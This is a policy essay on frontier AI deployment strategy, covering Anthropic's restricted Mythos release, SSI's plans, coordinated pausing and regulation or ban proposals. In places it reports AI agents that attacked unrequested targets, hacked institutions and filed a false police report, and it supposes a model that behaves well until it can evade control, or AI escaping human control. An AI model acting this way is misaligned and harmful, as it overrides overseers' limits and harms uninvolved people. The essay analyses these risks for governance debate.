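The stakes were much higher in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. People could have used the model to attack these systems just as well as to repair them.

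Anthropic therefore gave access to defenders first. The launch partners were eleven organisations whose software or networks many people depend on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of this class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first.

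Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join. Many worked in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then Anthropic had learned that the model was finding flaws faster than partners could check, report and repair them, so the company began to shift its support towards repairs. Advocates of iterative deployment have this kind of adjustment in mind, because under a plan written in 2025, all of the support might well have gone to finding flaws.

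Anthropic largely kept Mythos restricted and developed Claude Fable to offer Mythos-level abilities to the public, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Both lines continued after an interruption under US export controls. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply, and moved the Glasswing members into it. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security and biology researchers could use Mythos 5.2, while everyone else got Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

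So Anthropic widened access roughly as it had said it would, and waited until it thought it had the safeguards it had named. But it never published how good those safeguards had to be. In June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. Outsiders could later see that Anthropic thought its safeguards had become strong enough, but they had no agreed standard for judging them. OpenAI didn't publish a standard for Astra's safeguards that summer either.

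Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only for as long as the developer's lead lasts, which is a reason to get the model to defenders quickly but not to release it to everyone quickly. Nearly all of what Anthropic learned about repairs came from a couple of hundred organisations, which suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit of real use without a public release.

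### The plan to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to take the opposite approach. SSI's *Superintelligence is within reach* describes a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The company would improve its models' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and would sell nothing along the way. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

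The plan has an advantage over OpenAI's. A company without customers never has to decide whether to delay a product launch for another month of safety work. It also doesn't show rivals what to copy. But it has to get a great deal right without help, and the public would see nothing until near the end.

By November 2025 Sutskever was no longer sure about SSI's plan to go straight to superintelligence. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered, "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to arrive, and because there was a lot of value in powerful AI being out where people could see it. He said an essay about what AI will do is interesting, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". Over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying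 AI incrementally and in advance, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine what future systems will be like.

Sutskever also said that the straight-shot plan had always included gradual release, and that the only question was what a company should release first. He imagines a superintelligence as more like a brilliant fifteen-year-old than a finished expert. It could learn any job, but it would still have to go out and learn it. This makes it harder to prove a system safe before release. If the system does much of its learning at work, the version running hospitals two years later will differ somewhat from the one the developer tested in the laboratory, so somebody will have to keep checking it.

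SSI has not announced a new plan. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest in the company and supply about ten times as much computing power as it had before, and Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper. In August one of its investors said that a first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), which also reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for a product. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, no model appeared then or after another rumour in October. SSI still has no public product, and the best guide to its position is therefore Sutskever's remarks, which show that he is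 open to releasing something before superintelligence. If the reports of pressure are right, SSI faces demands for results from investors even though it has avoided having customers.

### Races, hidden progress and failures too large to learn from

Each public release can intensify competition by showing rivals what is possible and giving customers a reason to switch, so rivals rush out their own releases. In 2023 OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it change its plans for continuous deployment. Defenders of release can reply that secrecy also drives races, since a company that can't see its rivals' progress may assume they are ahead. Sutskever expects that visibly powerful AI will push competitors to work together on safety and make governments want to act.

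The response to Mythos Preview gives some support for this. Amodei called the model's discoveries perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks, and saw policymakers becoming more willing to act on them. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed people's minds by publishing what the model had found and letting partners confirm it, so a developer can warn the world about a model without releasing it to the public.

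Each public release also becomes a bigger step if progress inside the company speeds up. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and its own models then double the speed of its research. Each release then contains as much progress as a year of research used to produce. OpenAI's 2023 statement said that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, but that even one that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. Under iterative deployment, people would then have the least time to adjust during those final stages, when they would need it most.

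Developers could respond by releasing models sooner, before using them for research, as the AI Futures Project suggested. They could also slow the research, or publish what their unreleased models can do. Releasing sooner helps only if people notice what the models can do, and they may not. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that there was an "immense" gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it. Most people would learn little about a model's ability to do advanced research if they used it only as a search engine.

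The most serious objection to releasing step by step is that some failures could leave nobody able to learn from them. Patel told Sutskever that he could not think of another engineering field where people had made something safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them. This argument holds for aeroplanes because investigators can study the wreckage after a crash and use what they learn to improve other aeroplanes. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, or escaped human control for good, there might be nobody left to investigate and no chance to improve other systems.

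Linux turned out to be an awkward example. Five months after the interview, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found several flaws in the core of Linux that together could give an attacker complete control of a machine. Decades of use had removed the faults that ordinary users and human attackers ran into, but not the ones that only a more capable attacker would find. Developers may likewise learn little from one generation of AI about faults that appear only in the next. A model that behaves well because it can't yet get away with behaving badly would look safe at every step until it could. However, the developers of Linux have now repaired those flaws, which was possible because Anthropic gave the model to defenders before attackers had anything like it.

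Advocates of iterative release can argue that small steps make the first bad failure more likely to be survivable. That is true if danger grows gradually and weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face, after which the company tightened its rules, fits this argument. But the accident came from an internal test, not a public release, and a developer can learn from such small failures whether or not it is selling the model.

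OpenAI accepts that learning by release has a limit. In 2025 it wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them. In the 2026 principles, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Neither text specified how to recognise when to stop and solve such problems first.

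On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved further towards the people who want thresholds by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This keeps the small steps but adds a condition for moving from one to the next. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set or who would enforce it. They said the rules should apply to every leading developer, because OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and they did not want careful companies to be left behind.

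## The case for holding back only together with rivals

Altman and Brockman want rules for every leading developer because a company that holds back alone may mainly change who finishes first. Suppose company A will finish a dangerous model in twelve months, and a less careful rival, B, will finish one in fifteen. If A pauses for six months, B finishes first, in month fifteen. The first dangerous model then arrives three months later than it would have, and it comes from the less careful company. A can't delay it further by pausing longer on its own, because its lead is only three months. If both pause for six months, the first model arrives in month eighteen, and A still finishes first.

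The same reasoning applies to countries. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote about pacing, which means slowing AI progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that democracies can't safely slow down by more than American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they did, Amodei expected Chinese projects to overtake American ones. He therefore also wants to protect that lead. According to Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026), he would ban sales of powerful AI chips to China and crack down on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

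If distillation matters as much as Amodei fears, though, A's pause would gain more than three months, because a rival that makes much of its progress by copying A will slow down when A has nothing new to copy. How much more depends on how fast B could progress without A's help, which is hard to measure from outside.

People who accept this reasoning want promises that depend on what rivals do. A developer could promise to give way to a rival that is about to win, or developers could all promise to slow down together.

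### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the final stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

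Two companies in a close race each have a reason to skip a month of testing. If one drops out and lends the other its researchers and computers, the remaining company has time for that testing. OpenAI could have done this without an industry-wide agreement.

The Charter's commitment is strongest on the action, one of the six parts that a full commitment needs. Stopping work and then helping a competitor is far more than any safety framework requires. But the Charter doesn't specify whether helping means handing over computers, lending staff or only sharing research. OpenAI left that to "case-by-case agreements", which the rival would also have to accept.

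The trigger includes a probability and a deadline, but a better-than-even chance is a forecast, and two well-informed people can put the same company's chances at 20% and 70%. OpenAI also offered the figure only as an example. The Charter doesn't specify who judges whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, so presumably OpenAI would. The commitment has no end date, penalty or list of exceptions, although a company could use the term "value-aligned" to justify an exception. The Charter does state that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, which might have helped its directors defend a decision to honor the commitment to disappointed investors.

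For years OpenAI presented the clause as a real safeguard. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic is the kind of project OpenAI's Charter describes, so OpenAI should surrender the AGI race to it. The timing is at least plausible, since Amodei and OpenAI had both forecast systems of this kind before 2029. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic's plans, described the company in September as winning the AI race.

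OpenAI could still argue that the two companies are level, or that Anthropic isn't safe enough to deserve the help. The Charter gives nobody else the right to decide. Any promise of this kind would have the same problem. The race is most dangerous when two companies are close, and each can then sincerely believe that it is the leader. People can easily tell who should yield when one company is far ahead, but then there is little racing to prevent.

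The clause also suited a smaller industry. With half a dozen developers near the frontier, if one stops competing to help the leader, the others are still racing, and the people and computers it lends may speed the leader up.

In OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles, Altman neither repeated the promise nor withdrew it, although he wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause in it. OpenAI has not announced that the promise is void, but a rival would be unwise to count on it. The closest equivalent in the new principles is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will work with "other AGI efforts" on serious problems, and they would presumably resume competing afterwards.

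### Four proposals to slow down together

Anthropic proposed a shared slowdown in June 2026, four months after giving up its promise to stop alone. Its in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, said the company would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did so.

The campaign group ControlAI was unimpressed, and its staff published a post that month titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause*, which Amadori mentions in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. The title is fair, since a company that says what it would do if others stopped hasn't asked them to stop. Amadori wants worldwide restrictions on developing powerful AI, because restrictions on deploying it would come too late.

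In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the frontier developers asked the US government in July to back international work on the technical and institutional tools that the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Constantin counts 1,134 signers in July, and there were 1,386 by September. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever.

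The employees who signed argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing on its own. They asked for the means to slow down but had not yet asked anyone to do so, and signing committed neither them nor their employers to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down themselves, before the government got involved. Sutskever thought that slowing down would work only if it was international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

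By September the chief executives were discussing it too. Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, the means to check whether it keeps its safety promises.
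2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The United States and China might, for instance, agree to test models before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

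The steps need not come in this order, but the first makes the others more believable, because a company has little reason to hold back if nobody can check whether its rivals are keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to that first step at once.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, with no worse intentions but greater capability, could take over the entire internet. He didn't think a pause would have helped in 2023, when people first called for one, because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers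 could learn much more from the models of 2026, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it learning to make their models behave as intended.

Berkowitz recounts that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei within nine hours of the essay. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". The three gave their support in short social media posts, and Berkowitz was waiting to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant.

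OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had already argued in June that democratic processes should set the pace, instead of "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Pachocki made a similar argument for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control calls for slowdowns*. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and common ways to report incidents. A developer that promises to slow down when its rivals do will need such measurements to know whether they have.

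On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's own proposal for slowing down, which called for limits on superintelligence and proof of safeguards at each limit. Under OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress.

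OpenAI's leaders also made a statement in the post that doesn't depend on what rivals do. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it, and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. But a developer about to lose control of a system will probably believe it can control the system, so a promise not to build it in that case needs a trigger other than the developer's own belief.

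In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the post's two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the design, which would make developers prove something before they went further. But it is about right as a description of what OpenAI has to do today, because nobody has set the first limit.

The table compares what each of the four proposals would require of its own author if no rival joined in.

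| Proposal | What others would have to do | What its author must do if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | Slow down or pause in a way that outsiders can verify | Nothing |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government would support work on tools for slowing down | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Admit evaluators, agree on standards and limits, coordinate across borders | Admit evaluators |
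| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Accept shared limits and prove safeguards at each | Never build superintelligence that takes control from people, with OpenAI as the judge |

In the meantime, the companies are still bound by their existing safety frameworks. Only Anthropic has a specific new duty, which is to admit evaluators, and that doesn't by itself slow anything down.

Anthropic went a little further on the day that OpenAI published its limits. Amodei proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for them. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between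 the two waits gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

### Coordinated pausing

None of these proposals sets out what rivals should do on the day one company discovers something dangerous. An older scheme does. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, divide it into five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
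2. If a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause related work as well.
4. Developers study the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Under such an arrangement, OpenAI would have alerted Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the others in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. These rivals would have paused any training likely to produce the same ability, even if their own models were months away from it. No rival could have used the 25 days that OpenAI's staff spent working out new security controls to catch up.

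A developer that has to stop alone after a failed test has a reason to test leniently or dispute the result. Having every developer stop removes that incentive, because the company that failed doesn't fall behind. But that company has to reveal to its competitors roughly what its model can do. The competitors have to stop work because of a danger they didn't create, and will be tempted to decide that their own projects aren't "related". A false alarm would also be very expensive, since it would stop several companies instead of one.

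How well the scheme handles these temptations depends on who runs it, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. An auditor improves on a bare agreement because it sees every company's results and can judge whether the trigger has occurred. Only the legal version adds a penalty that a company can't negotiate away. Alaga and Schuett found the idea promising overall, but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

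### What a promise is worth while everyone waits

A company that promises to slow down only if everyone else does may never have to, because one developer or country could refuse, or nobody may be able to check whether the others have slowed down. The magazine Reason called Amodei's hopes for coordination with China naive, and quoted his admission that either side might have secret models that it doesn't test. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having the same second thoughts as the American executives.

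If two willing companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. They could avoid this by agreeing on a starting date and on how many companies must sign before anyone is bound, much as a crowdfunding site charges nobody until enough people have pledged. None of the four proposals sets such a date or number.

Whether an agreement would then hold depends on what the companies want. Suppose each of two companies assigns 3 points to both slowing down, 1 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. Whether they keep the agreement depends on how many points each assigns to racing ahead while the other slows down.

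If racing while the other company slows down is worth 2 points, each company prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so clear promises and good inspections would be enough. If it is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, and the agreement will hold only if cheating carries a penalty of more than 1 point. The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay talked as if they were in the first situation, but their critics suspect they are in the second.

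David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Reason also thought the companies could simply slow down themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman did put off OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Neither decision is a good test of willingness to slow development, since a company can train models just as fast whether it is public or private. An equal slowdown would also keep every company in its current place, which is more awkward for Anthropic because Karpf thought it was in first place.

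One can reply to Sacks that a company may be sincere and still decline to stop alone, because this position holds that stopping alone is useless. That reply is good against a demand for a long pause but weaker against a demand for a short one. In the opening example, A could pause alone for almost three months, delay the dangerous model by that long, and still finish first. A company that believes in shared restraint can therefore hold back alone for up to the length of its lead without falling behind, and it is reasonable to judge its sincerity by how much of that lead it gives up.

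By that standard, the companies have done something, but not much. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has its waiting period and its six weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so investors don't seem to have minded, and the company could probably have offered more.

A conditional promise can also be useful before anyone has to keep it. Schulman signed the July letter partly to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In the game where racing ahead is worth 2 points, a company slows down only if it expects the other to, so it helps to learn that the other company's chief executive and chief scientist want the same thing. Some of the necessary tools will also take time to build, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, argued in the letter's comments for building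 them before anyone needs them. If developers don't work out how to inspect one another until a model is clearly dangerous, they won't be able to tell at that point whether the condition for slowing down has been met.

The AI Futures Project wants someone to pause before rivals agree to do the same. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The commitment is still conditional, but the condition determines whether the pause continues rather than whether it starts, which avoids the deadlock. The drawback is that the American lead would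 shrink during the negotiations.

Amodei rejects this, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree partly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, and that American companies might get most of that time from their own lead and from export controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the lead is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, then even if all American developers kept a promise to slow down together, they would not have enough time unless China joined them.

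## The case for leaving the decision to governments and the public

Whether a developer fixes its rules early, decides as it goes or waits for its rivals, it still chooses how to deploy AGI. Many people think no company should make that choice. They would leave it to a legislature, regulator, court or group of governments, whose decisions would bind the developer regardless of what it had promised.

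US Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies lack the legitimacy to make this decision themselves, saying "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This argument applies even to a careful company. Like a good builder who still needs a permit, the company can't consent on behalf of other people who have an interest in what it does.

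Companies also have a conflict of interest, since they earn money from releasing the models whose safety they judge. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that letting an industry make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk is "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei partly agrees, and has warned that people should not trust big tech to regulate itself, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

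Finally, the companies impose risks on people who have no say, including people who never chose to use their products. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, alleges that AI agents acting without human control tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these institutions had agreed to take part in a test. The alleged harm was limited, but some people inside the companies fear much worse. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, as calling an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome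 of the current path.

### Distrust of self-regulation

Karpf, responding to Amodei's September essay, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which the company could revise whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

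Amodei's November proposals would require evaluators by law, which answers the point about force. The point about pay still stands, because a law can require a company to admit evaluators without making them independent of it.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led a public attack on the company called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories six days later.

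The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links Verdon to e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. The statement is good evidence that its signatories distrust Anthropic, but people with such different views are unlikely to agree on who should decide instead, and the statement doesn't propose anyone. It is therefore poor evidence of support for any particular law.

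Amodei's essay of 30 November defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because they copy whatever helps it recruit, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", as he thinks they are, then pulling rivals up to them is too small a benefit to justify speeding up the race. Amodei also leaves the objection about legitimacy unanswered, because he explains why Anthropic thinks it should be in front but not why people outside Anthropic should have to accept its judgement.

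### Regulated development

The mildest proposal lets companies keep building AI under a regulator's supervision. In June 2026 Amodei suggested copying the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An approved outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment, but only on the grounds of those dangers.

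In November he set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. It takes the form of Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period, which an agency may lengthen.
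5. The law paces the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June Amodei proposed letting the government block deployment, and in November he proposed letting it also block training and use inside the company if these posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Under a law like this, a regulator could have ordered Anthropic's staff to stop using Claude Mythos during the months when only they and selected partners had it. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such orders, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power despite "many huge problems" because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks for the public.

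A company seeking friendly regulation would normally ask for a federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Critics such as Karpf still have some reason to suspect him of wanting friendly regulation, since Anthropic already does much of what the law would require and some of its rivals would have to start from nothing.

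The proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Republicans in Congress have done little about AI. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they would still have to deal with a president who has resisted regulation.

### A pause first, then a treaty

The AI Futures Project would have governments pause AI development before negotiating how to continue it. Lifland's immediate pause would lead to one of two plans. Under Plan A, which the group described in the scenario *AI 2040*, countries would agree to slow AI development together. If the talks failed, the United States would follow Plan B, resuming development slowly while trying to slow China's development too.

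Lifland would also accept a treaty like *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from MIRI. Under that draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) allows for domestic regulation to come first and describes four things the US government could do alone.

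The simplest option is a temporary pause in training. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to answer customers' requests with existing models. The companies would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training.

A looser rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests making companies publish nearly everything they do with the 25%. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then pay for the work itself but have to share the results with its competitors.

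Alternatively, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait would be at least three times as long as Amodei's. The public would also usually have seen a model before companies used it to help build its successors.

The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the limit is 1% per month for each of three companies. If all three were at that limit, their combined risk would reach about 40% in seventeen months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

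The AI Futures Project says its limit is "enormously high". It chose the number by assuming that AI would have a 75% chance of taking over if companies went at full speed, and that the United States could reduce this to around 40% alone while staying ahead of China. These figures are illustrative, but they explain why the group wants a treaty. If they were even roughly right, even a well-run national regulator would be permitting a risk that hardly anyone would knowingly accept.

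### Prohibition

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. That wording would have banned AGI itself, leaving no question of how to deploy it.

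The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which Stan reports is defined as any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that in 2023. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired staff and set rules. After that, a developer would have to get a charter from the department, submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

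Sanders and Casar base part of their case on the developers' own commitments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outran their safeguards, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. This is too harsh on OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training for two weeks. But the sponsors' case doesn't depend on every company having broken its word, because they want a law to replace promises that companies can rewrite themselves.

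The bill's weakest part is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. They include deceiving people, helping someone design a weapon of mass destruction, and being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the bill would ban models that people already use. Sanders and Casar could fix this by defining the characteristics more narrowly, but under the current text, a developer would have trouble knowing whether it was already breaking the law.

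Several AI company employees endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, did not, although he wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause of some years may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to making the ban permanent and to the United States imposing it alone. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by ControlAI, but private members' bills like his rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

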